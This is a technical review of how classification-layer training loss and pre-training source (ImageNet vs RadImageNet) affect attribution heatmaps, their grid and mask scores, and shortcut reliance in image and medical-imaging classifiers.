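A two-class classifier might give a picture of a horse logits of 2 for horse and −2 for cow. The binary cross-entropy loss, summed over both classes, is then 0.25. Adding 3 to both logits raises it to 1.32, because the cow logit becomes positive and so wrongly indicates a cow. Training with binary cross-entropy therefore favors a layer that produces the original logits over one that produces the shifted logits. Training with softmax cross-entropy favors neither, because the softmax probability of horse is 0.98 in both cases.

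Training also discourages the classification layer from including generic features in the heatmap. With 1,000 classes, a feature that appears in most photographs is usually evidence against any given class, so giving it a large positive weight for every class increases the training loss.

Binary cross-entropy removes shifts that vary from image to image, but a nearly constant shift may remain if the layer has bias terms. Suppose $v$ adds about 3 to the logits of every image. Lowering all the biases by 3 cancels the effect on the loss, but a heatmap shows only the contributions of the features, not the biases, so it still includes the common term.

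### What the loss did to the grid scores

The table shows the grid scores for LRP on ResNet-50.

| Pre-training | Softmax cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 40 |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 18 |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | 32 |
| Labels | 9% | 32% | 23 |

Every backbone improved, and the gains are large for a change that affects only the classification layer. Gairola and colleagues conclude that how this layer is trained matters much more than the kind of pre-training. The three self-supervised backbones support this when the layer is trained with softmax cross-entropy, since their scores lie within four points of each other. The full table, however, shows that both matter for LRP. With binary cross-entropy, the backbones range from 32% to 92%, a spread of 60 points, while changing the loss moved none of them by more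 than 40. A supervised backbone with binary cross-entropy also scored well below a self-supervised one with softmax cross-entropy.

The ranking of backbones is also weak evidence about how training with labels, self-supervision or captions affects heatmaps in general. CLIP was trained on different images as well as a different task, and each kind of self-supervision has its own training recipe. The supervised backbone had already been trained once with its own classification layer, which may have shaped its features in ways a new layer can't undo.

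Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient did not show the same improvement. Grad-CAM already does well on ordinary grids, so it may have had less to gain. Input×Gradient probably didn't benefit because the pixel-level gradients of a deep network are speckled, and a better last layer doesn't remove the speckle. The softmax shift can't explain either exception, since it alters the heatmaps of both methods too.

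Classifiers with several layers extracted more class-specific features than a single linear layer did, which made the heatmaps more class-specific too. One likely reason is that a linear layer gives each feature map a fixed weight per class, whereas hidden units switch on and off depending on the image, so the weight can vary between images. However, a classifier with hidden layers can compute functions that a linear one can't, so its predictions will generally differ as well. Its final layer is still linear, and softmax cross-entropy still allows all its class scores to shift by the same amount without changing the loss. Gairola and colleagues found that the classification layer affected the heatmaps of vision transformers too.

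### How training could produce a shift

That softmax cross-entropy permits a shift doesn't prove that training produces one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c} = (p_c - y_c)\,\bar{A}$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1, so these gradients cancel when summed over the classes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a fixed multiple of each gradient, which leaves the average of the class vectors where it started.

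Gairola and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update by the size of that weight's recent gradients. For example, if the gradients call for changing three classes' weights on one feature by +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3 units, SGD changes them in those proportions, so the changes sum to zero. Adam's first update changes all three weights by the same amount, in the directions +1, −1 and −1, so their average shifts.

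Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, found this drift in language models, which choose the next word the same way an image classifier chooses a class. With standard Adam, the average word vector in their smaller experiments was 63–82% as long as a typical word vector. A version of Adam that scales all the words alike reduced this to 1–3%. They trace the drift to some words being much more frequent than others, so it may be weaker for photograph collections with balanced classes.

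Some matching evidence comes from a CNN trained with SGD. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) subtracted the average heatmap of the other classes from the heatmaps of a VGG-16 fine-tuned on birds. The results looked almost the same as the originals, as one would expect if the common term was small.

A simple test for the frozen backbones would be to subtract the average class vector from each softmax layer, which changes no prediction, and score the heatmaps again. If the DINO score rose from 52% to about 92%, the shift would account for most of the effect of the loss. If it stayed near 52%, the layers trained with the two losses must weigh the features differently.

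### Explaining the difference between two classes

The common term cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. In the duck example, the heatmap for duck minus swan gives +8 to the duck's cell and −8 to the swan's, whether or not every cell has gained 100 units. Differences are also all that the prediction depends on, as Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, show by rewriting the softmax:

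$$p_a = \frac{1}{\sum_b e^{-(S_a - S_b)}}$$

Two equivalent classification layers with scores of 65.7% and 11.9% would produce the same heatmap if the method explained a difference of logits. Both layers give the same classifier, so the gap between their scores comes from the choice of output to explain.

Explaining the probability has a similar effect. Its gradient is a weighted difference of logit gradients:

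$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_{j\neq c}\alpha_j\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x}\Big), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_c}$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, so any common term drops out, and the classes that come closest to winning count most.

Eriksson and colleagues tested whether this weighted difference explains the decision better than the logit. Nudging pixels along it raised the probability and the accuracy of nine ImageNet networks, while nudging them along the plain gradient of the logit mostly raised the logit. They then took bird photographs for which VGG-16's prediction was uncertain and blurred everything except the areas that Grad-CAM marked as positive for the second most likely species. That species' probability relative to the most likely one rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with logit heatmaps and to 0.76 with weighted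 differences.

Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit deliberately, to keep changes in other classes out of the explanation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) illustrates the drawback with a picture of a train. Evidence for "locomotive" lowers the probability of "passenger car", but a heatmap of the logit doesn't show this. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for explaining the probability, on the grounds that its gradient best captures an input's effect on the class output. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), CAM-type methods tended to do better when they explained probabilities, and methods like Integrated Gradients when they explained logits. A benchmark that doesn't state which output it explains is therefore hard to compare with others.

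*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains differences between class logits to separate similar species and car models, using linear layers trained with Adam on a frozen CLIP backbone. It raised Grad-CAM's localization score from 0.582 to 0.629 on birds, but only from 0.561 to 0.565 on cars. These gains are far smaller than those from changing the loss on ResNet-50. The two sets of gains are not directly comparable, however, because the data and scores differ and Finer-CAM by default subtracts only 0.6 times the competing logit, which leaves 40% of any term the two logits share.

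### A better account or a different classifier

Two networks with equivalent classification layers are the same classifier, so a higher grid score for one can't mean that it relies more on the duck. The higher score also doesn't make the other network's heatmap false. If a logit contains 100 units from every cell, a heatmap that shows them is faithful to the logit, but it doesn't explain why the network preferred "duck".

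Layers trained with different losses have different weights and will generally disagree about some images. *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (2025) found that networks trained with binary cross-entropy usually have a wider gap between the scores of correct and incorrect classes than those trained with cross-entropy. That study trained the features as well, but a new layer on frozen features can also learn to use them differently. A rise from 52% to 92% may come partly from removing a common term, partly from a classifier that uses more class-specific features, and partly from an attribution method that happens to work better on the new weights.

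Gairola and colleagues also ran pixel-deletion tests. On conventional backbones, binary cross-entropy consistently improved the results only for LRP. This is evidence that LRP's better-localized heatmaps also describe their own networks better. For the other methods, better localization does not reliably indicate a better description of the network.

Even the LRP result tests each of its two heatmaps on a different classifier. One classifier may simply lose confidence faster than the other as pixels are removed, and softmax and sigmoid outputs respond differently to removed pixels. Testing both heatmaps on a single classifier would remove this difference. The output used for scoring also matters. In the grid with 100 extra units per cell, blanking any photograph lowers the duck logit by at least 100 units, but the part of this drop shared by all classes cancels in the softmax. A deletion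 test scored by logits would give a heatmap a better score for including the shared term, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend using probabilities or accuracy.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, derived the same shift for class activation maps and added a second classification layer to frozen networks. The original softmax layer still makes the prediction, and the new layer, trained with binary cross-entropy, supplies the heatmap. In the weighted version of this loss, the correct class counts as much as the 999 incorrect classes together. The table shows how often a box drawn from the heatmap matched the annotated ImageNet box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

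| Network and heatmap | Softmax layer | New layer, weighted | New layer, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 59.5% | 59.6% | 60.7% |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 49.0% | 59.4% | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 60.8% | 62.7% | 59.8% |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 55.3% | 53.6% | 47.2% |

Binary cross-entropy is not enough to guarantee a good heatmap. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM improved by ten points with weighting and dropped sharply without it. On ResNet-50, it got slightly worse even with weighting, which is consistent with Grad-CAM being an exception on the frozen backbones. A more basic problem with the method is that the heatmap explains a layer that did not make the prediction. If the two layers use different features, a well-placed heatmap may hide what led to the classification.

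Some developers train networks with a penalty on attribution outside the object, hoping to stop them from relying on the background. Setpal and Liu warn that a network could reduce this penalty by changing only the common term, which would improve its heatmaps but leave its predictions just as dependent on the background. They therefore apply their penalty to differences between classes.

Transformer studies now use a similar protocol. *DAVE* (2026) trains a linear layer on a frozen DINO transformer and scores 2×2 grids, where chance is 25%. Following common practice, it discards grids with no positive attribution. But a strongly negative common term produces such grids. In the duck example, subtracting 10 units from every cell leaves no positive attribution, and discarding the grid would hide the problem.

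The last layer only partly determines a heatmap. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) used object boxes during training to improve later class activation maps, then repeated the training with frozen backbones to measure how much of the gain remained. With a frozen backbone, ConvNeXt-T, a recent CNN, kept none of the gain and scored 0.254, below the 0.291 it reached with ordinary training. The transformer Swin-T kept 21% of the gain. In that method, most of the improvement came from changes to the features, which a new layer on a frozen backbone can't make.

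## Pre-training source, shortcuts and agreement with expert masks

Pre-training can change a heatmap's score on an expert mask by changing which parts of the image the network relies on, or how well an attribution method shows them. Most studies examine either what the network relies on or its heatmaps, but not both. Some researchers planted shortcuts in medical images and measured accuracy without making heatmaps, while others compared heatmaps with masks without measuring what the networks relied on.

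### Planted shortcuts with the association reversed

*RadImageNet* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is a medical alternative to ImageNet of about the same size, with 1.35 million images in 165 classes. It covers MRI, ultrasound and computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of the body from many X-ray measurements, but it contains no ordinary X-rays.

Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, fine-tuned networks from both sources to detect lung masses in chest X-rays and CT scans. They added one of three artefacts to some of the training images that showed a mass: a small tag near the upper left corner, slight smoothing like that of a scanner's denoising software, or faint random noise. The smoothing and the noise were too weak to see. For a fourth shortcut, they selected X-rays so that being female correlated with having atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). They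 varied the share of positive images with the shortcut from none to all.

They tested each network twice, first with the artefact on the positive images, as in training, and then in a reversed test with the artefact on the negative images. Suppose a mass adds 2 units to a network's score and a tag adds 3. In the ordinary test, a tagged scan with a mass scores 5 and an untagged healthy scan scores 0. In the reversed test, the scan with the mass scores 2 and the tagged healthy scan scores 3, so every healthy scan ranks above every scan with a mass and the AUROC is 0. An AUROC far below 0.5 in the reversed test therefore means that the artefact affects the network's score more than the disease does.

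The two sources gave similar AUROCs in the ordinary test but not in the reversed one. On CT scans, as the association with the tag grew stronger, the reversed AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for ImageNet networks and to 0.22 for RadImageNet networks. With denoising as the shortcut, it fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet and from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet. Juodelyte and colleagues call RadImageNet robust to shortcut learning, which fits the denoising result better than the tag result, since an AUROC of 0.22 means the tag still affects the ranking more than the disease does in most comparisons.

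RadImageNet networks also lost less performance on X-rays with tags, denoising or the sex imbalance. Their advantage was smaller for the sex imbalance, averaging 0.12, but was statistically significant. The main results are for ResNet-50, and three other CNNs gave similar results.

There were two exceptions. On X-rays with added noise, both kinds of network relied heavily on the shortcut. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that RadImageNet gave no protection because it has no X-rays, in which noise varies independently from pixel to pixel. In CT scans, where noise forms streaks, RadImageNet networks resisted the shortcut better.

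The other exception concerns networks trained from random weights. On X-rays, they seemed unaffected by the shortcuts, but mainly because they classified the images as negative regardless of content. On CT scans, where the classes were balanced, they deteriorated about as much as the ImageNet networks. So, at least on CT, ImageNet pre-training does not seem to have caused the weakness, but unlike RadImageNet pre-training, it did not reduce it.

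The X-ray results for lung masses come from only 83 test images. The RadImageNet networks also trained for an average of 141 passes through the data, compared with 72 for the other group, so the two groups differed in more than their starting weights.

### An explanation from spatial frequencies

Why would photographs leave a network more open to shortcuts? Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, looked for an answer in spatial frequencies. Low frequencies make up the broad shading of an image and high frequencies its edges and fine texture. For each network, they took the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels, $X$, and added up the strength of its Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}(X)$ over all directions $\phi$ at each frequency $\omega$:

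$$\mathrm{PSD}(\omega) = \int_0^{2\pi} \big|\mathcal{F}(X)(\omega\cos\phi,\ \omega\sin\phi)\big|\,d\phi$$

A high value means that the network is sensitive to changes at that frequency. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet were most sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while those pre-trained on RadImageNet were most sensitive to low ones, and this difference largely remained after fine-tuning. Noise and denoising mainly alter the middle and high frequencies, so ImageNet networks are well suited to detecting them.

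This overlap could be a coincidence, so Lu and colleagues edited the source images and repeated the pre-training. When they removed fine detail from ImageNet, the resulting networks resisted the shortcuts at least as well as the original RadImageNet networks. When they strengthened the high frequencies in RadImageNet, its networks learned the shortcuts. Because these are interventions, they are much better evidence than the overlap. However, blurring hides the differences between similar classes, so the team merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into three, and the easier task may have contributed to the ImageNet networks' resistance.

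Lu and colleagues did not test tags or sex, and frequencies may not explain the results for either. For tags, Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that an ImageNet network has learned to detect letters because they help it recognize objects such as computer keyboards, while letters don't consistently appear with any RadImageNet label.

ImageNet networks also take frequency shortcuts on ImageNet itself. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) found classes that networks could recognize from a small subset of an image's frequencies. Accuracy dropped more on these classes than on others when the images were in unfamiliar styles.

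But ImageNet pre-training can also protect against a shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained an 18-layer ResNet to tell dogs from cats in photographs where the animals' colour predicted the label. The network trained from scratch depended on colour, while the one pre-trained on ImageNet depended more on the animals, which it had already learned to recognise. Whether the pre-training source is medical may matter less than whether the network learns features from it that the new task needs.

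### Chest drains and other limits of medical pre-training

The planted artefacts are simple compared with the shortcuts in hospital data. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier DenseNet-121 with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. They attached linear classifiers to a frozen ResNet-50 from MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on chest X-rays and medical text. With this setup, the AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

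The smaller gap might suggest that this network depends less on drains, but Pedersen and colleagues did not run an ImageNet backbone for comparison. They also inspected five images labelled as having no drains and found drains in three of them. They still saw signs of a shortcut, because the network's confidence rose sharply in the late layers, where an earlier study had found that small, localized shortcuts appear. That evidence is indirect, since the rise in confidence could have another cause.

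Robustness to one kind of change may not extend to another. In *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss* (2026), a RadImageNet ResNet-50 ranked first among frozen networks on four diagnostic tasks, but last or nearly last when image brightness changed. This is partly because the transformers in the comparison rescaled each image first, which cancels most changes in brightness.

Accuracy on ordinary test sets is a poor guide to choosing between RadImageNet and ImageNet. Mei and colleagues reported that RadImageNet raised the AUROC on eight tasks by 0.9 to 9.4 percentage points. Frees, Bolling and Bhagirath (2025), in *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures*, re-examined two of those tasks, knee MRI and breast ultrasound, and found no evidence of an advantage. On dental X-rays, *RadImageNet and ImageNet as Datasets for Transfer Learning* reported average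 AUROCs of 0.68 for RadImageNet and 0.74 for ImageNet on one dataset, and 0.76 and 0.75 respectively on another. None of these comparisons would reveal a difference in shortcut reliance like the one in the reversed tests.

### ResNet-50 with and without ImageNet weights

Cedro and Chlebus examined whether pre-training improves the match between heatmaps and masks. They trained seven CNNs from scratch and fine-tuned four pre-trained networks, two of them vision transformers. Only two of the pre-trained networks share an architecture with a network trained from scratch: a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and a DenseNet-121 pre-trained on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays.

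The table gives the relevance rank accuracy of ResNet-50, averaged over 600 heatmaps from three training runs. In each cell, the first number is for training from scratch and the second for ImageNet pre-training. Feature permutation swaps one patch at a time between images and measures how much the network's performance changes. The last row is the mask's average share of the image, which approximates the chance level.

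| Method | COVID-19 X-rays | Pets | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.288 / 0.247 | 0.331 / 0.367 | 0.020 / 0.019 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.214 / 0.201 | 0.339 / 0.358 | 0.020 / 0.018 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.216 / 0.198 | 0.336 / 0.356 | 0.019 / 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.229 / 0.266 | 0.373 / 0.458 | 0.017 / 0.017 |
| Feature permutation | 0.279 / 0.292 | 0.328 / 0.372 | 0.015 / 0.019 |
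| Chance, approximately | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.014 |

Pre-training raised the score of every method on the pet photographs, but on the COVID-19 X-rays it raised the scores of two methods and lowered those of three. Accuracy can't easily explain these differences, because the AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 in all four cases. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so the pre-trained network may have relied more on the animals, as the network in the colour experiment did. Its heatmaps would then fall on the animals more often without being any more faithful.

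On the collapsed lungs, all the scores for agreement between heatmaps and masks are close to chance. Pre-training raised the classification AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87 here, but the heatmaps did not match the masks any better.

DenseNet-121 gives a cleaner comparison on the collapsed lungs, since both versions reached an AUROC of 0.86. The gradient's score fell from 0.033 when the network was trained from scratch to 0.014 after pre-training on CheXpert, and that of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.032 to 0.019. Pre-training on chest X-rays thus lowered the scores from about twice the chance level to chance or slightly above it. Drains may partly explain this. According to Pedersen and colleagues, earlier work found that in CheXpert, too, networks do better on images with drains, so this network may have learned the shortcut before fine-tuning began. If it did, a faithful heatmap would highlight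 the drain and miss the mask. Cedro and Chlebus did not test for this.

Across both pairs, 30 of 60 statistical comparisons were significant, 15 in favour of pre-training and 15 in favour of training from scratch. But the CheXpert DenseNet did not converge on the COVID-19 or pet images. Without those comparisons, 16 significant results remain, again split evenly if one tie counts for training from scratch. All eight in favour of pre-training come from the ImageNet ResNet-50. "No consistent effect" is a fair summary of the total, but the two networks behaved differently.

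Mei and colleagues had reported a clearer benefit from RadImageNet pre-training. They thresholded Grad-CAM heatmaps and measured their overlap with outlined lesions using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. RadImageNet networks scored 0.29 on thyroid nodules, compared with 0.18 for ImageNet networks. On breast lesions, the scores were 0.16 and 0.14. The gain was larger for the thyroid, and RadImageNet includes thyroid ultrasound but, as Frees and colleagues note, no breast disease. However, the RadImageNet networks also classified the thyroid images better, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.76, so their better heatmaps may partly reflect higher accuracy. The artificial-lesion study tried to remove this confounder by matching accuracy, and brain-scan pre-training still gave better heatmaps than ImageNet.

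### Two-sided precision

Relevance rank accuracy ignores whether attribution counts for or against the class. Cedro and Chlebus therefore proposed a second score, Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP), which expects positive attribution inside the mask and negative attribution outside it. With $R^+$ and $R^-$ as the sizes of the positive and negative scores,

$$\text{DPP} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sum_{p\in G}R^+_p}{\sum_{p}R^+_p} + \frac{\sum_{p\notin G}R^-_p}{\sum_{p}R^-_p}\right)$$

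The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP scored between 0.495 and 0.504 for every network on every dataset. A random signed heatmap would score 0.5, but so can a heatmap that localizes the animal well. Suppose a heatmap puts 90% of its positive attribution and 90% of its negative attribution on the animal. The fraction of positive attribution on the animal is 0.9, the fraction of negative attribution off it is 0.1, and the average is 0.5. Whenever positive and negative scores are mixed in the same places, as they often are in gradient heatmaps, DPP is 0.5 wherever those places are.

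Grad-CAM's heatmaps contain no negative scores, so the second fraction is 0 and DPP is half the relevance mass accuracy. Cedro and Chlebus give 0 as the baseline for such methods, but a random positive heatmap would score half the mask's share of the image. On the pet images, the random heatmap would score 0.15, while Grad-CAM scored 0.181 on the ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 0.225 on the pre-trained one. On the collapsed-lung images, the random heatmap would score 0.007, and Grad-CAM scored 0.009 on both networks.

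### Randomized weights and model size

ImageNet pre-training had a much more consistent effect when Cedro and Chlebus randomized the weights of ten layers of ResNet-50 and measured how much each heatmap changed. They calculated the change as one minus the absolute correlation with the original heatmap, so 0 means the pattern did not change and 1 means no resemblance remains.

| Method | From scratch | ImageNet pre-training |
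|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.848 | 0.998 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.713 | 0.994 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.801 | 0.996 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.593 | 0.904 |
| Feature permutation | 0.857 | 0.986 |

They conclude that pre-training strengthens the link between heatmaps and learned weights. The result is evidence against the idea that the pre-trained network's heatmaps only trace edges. But it would also occur if randomizing ten layers did more damage to a pre-trained network.

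Model size made little difference to the mask scores. Cedro and Chlebus compared networks of different sizes within three families: ResNets with 11 to 43 million parameters, DenseNets with 7 to 18 million, and two transformers with 86 and 303 million. They found no significant difference in 48 of 90 tests. The largest network came first in 11 of the other 42. With two to four networks in each family, it would come first in a quarter to a half of the tests by chance. These results, especially as most of the differences were small, are evidence against expecting better heatmaps from larger networks, but they don't show that larger networks have worse ones.

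### One score for two unknowns

A simple calculation shows why a mask score can't answer either question alone. Let $q$ be the share of the network's evidence that lies inside the mask, and $m$ the share of the image that the mask covers. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the heatmap's attribution follows the network's evidence and the rest is spread evenly over the image. Relevance mass accuracy is then

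$$fq + (1-f)m$$

On the COVID-19 X-rays, Grad-CAM on the pre-trained ResNet-50 had a mass accuracy of about 0.24, and $m$ is about 0.18. If the network used only the infected area ($q = 1$), this score would mean that only 7% of the heatmap followed the network's evidence. If just 30% of the network's evidence were in the infected area, the same score would mean that half of the heatmap followed it. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a nearly worthless heatmap from a moderately faithful one.

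A more faithful heatmap can score lower if the network relies on a shortcut. If only 5% of the evidence lies inside the mask, raising $f$ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the score from 0.15 to 0.08. Results with planted shortcuts suggest that the source of pre-training can change $q$ a great deal. If it also does so in the networks of Cedro and Chlebus, their scores combine that change with any change in $f$. The reversed tests measure reliance but involve no heatmaps, so they cannot show whether a heatmap is faithful.

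Near-zero scores on collapsed lungs are therefore consistent with networks that use drains or other shortcuts, as Cedro and Chlebus suspect, but also with attribution methods that fail on very small targets. Looking at the heatmaps can't show which explanation is right, because Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlight a watermark even when the network never saw one in training. Removing part of the image is more informative because it tests what the network relies on without using an attribution method. Sourget and colleagues mention an earlier study in which COVID-19 classifiers could still tell healthy from sick patients after the lungs were removed from the images, especially if the classifiers had not been pre-trained on a related task.

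### Measuring reliance and mask agreement together

Medical studies still tend to treat agreement with expert masks as the goal. *Cerebrovascular diagnosis using CTA-based intracranial aneurysm classification via transfer learning* found that transfer learning made Grad-CAM heatmaps more focused and aligned them with experts' outlines of aneurysms. It took this as a sign that the network had become better at identifying clinically meaningful features. The heatmaps are consistent with that interpretation but can't establish it.

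Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured reliance, mask agreement and faithfulness on the same networks, but varied the training objective rather than the pre-training. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that correlated with the label, or a tint over the whole image. To measure reliance, they subtracted a network's accuracy on the shortcut alone from its accuracy on the clothing alone.

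One objective trained the network on extra copies of the images that showed only the clothing. Two others penalized attribution outside the clothing or pushed the heatmap towards its outline. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the results were quite different:

- Training on the clothing alone shifted reliance most clearly from the shortcut to the clothing, at least for squares and strongly predictive backgrounds. When the shortcut no longer predicted the label, accuracy rose by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The heatmaps moved only modestly towards the mask.
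- The two objectives that acted on the heatmap raised relevance mass accuracy by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy by 1.6 points at most.

The networks whose heatmaps gained the most agreement with the mask were not the ones whose behaviour improved most, and faithfulness did not track either improvement. When the backgrounds were most predictive, training on the clothing alone improved accuracy and reduced reliance on the shortcut, but all six attribution methods then did worse on a faithfulness test that alters pixels in order of attribution. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a heatmap can do very well on such a test because it highlights the shortcut the network uses.

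They also tested an ImageNet-pre-trained vision transformer, which was more accurate to begin with and left less room for improvement. Since it differs from the ResNet-18 in both architecture and pre-training, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

The CT scans with planted tags would allow a direct test of pre-training, because radiologists have marked the lesions and the experimenters know where they put each tag. They could erase the tag, measure how far the output falls, do the same for the lesion, and compare each effect with the attribution at that location. If RadImageNet pre-training halved both the tag's effect on the output and its attribution, the heatmaps would have reflected the change in the network. If the tag's effect fell but its attribution stayed the same, the heatmaps would not have reflected the change.
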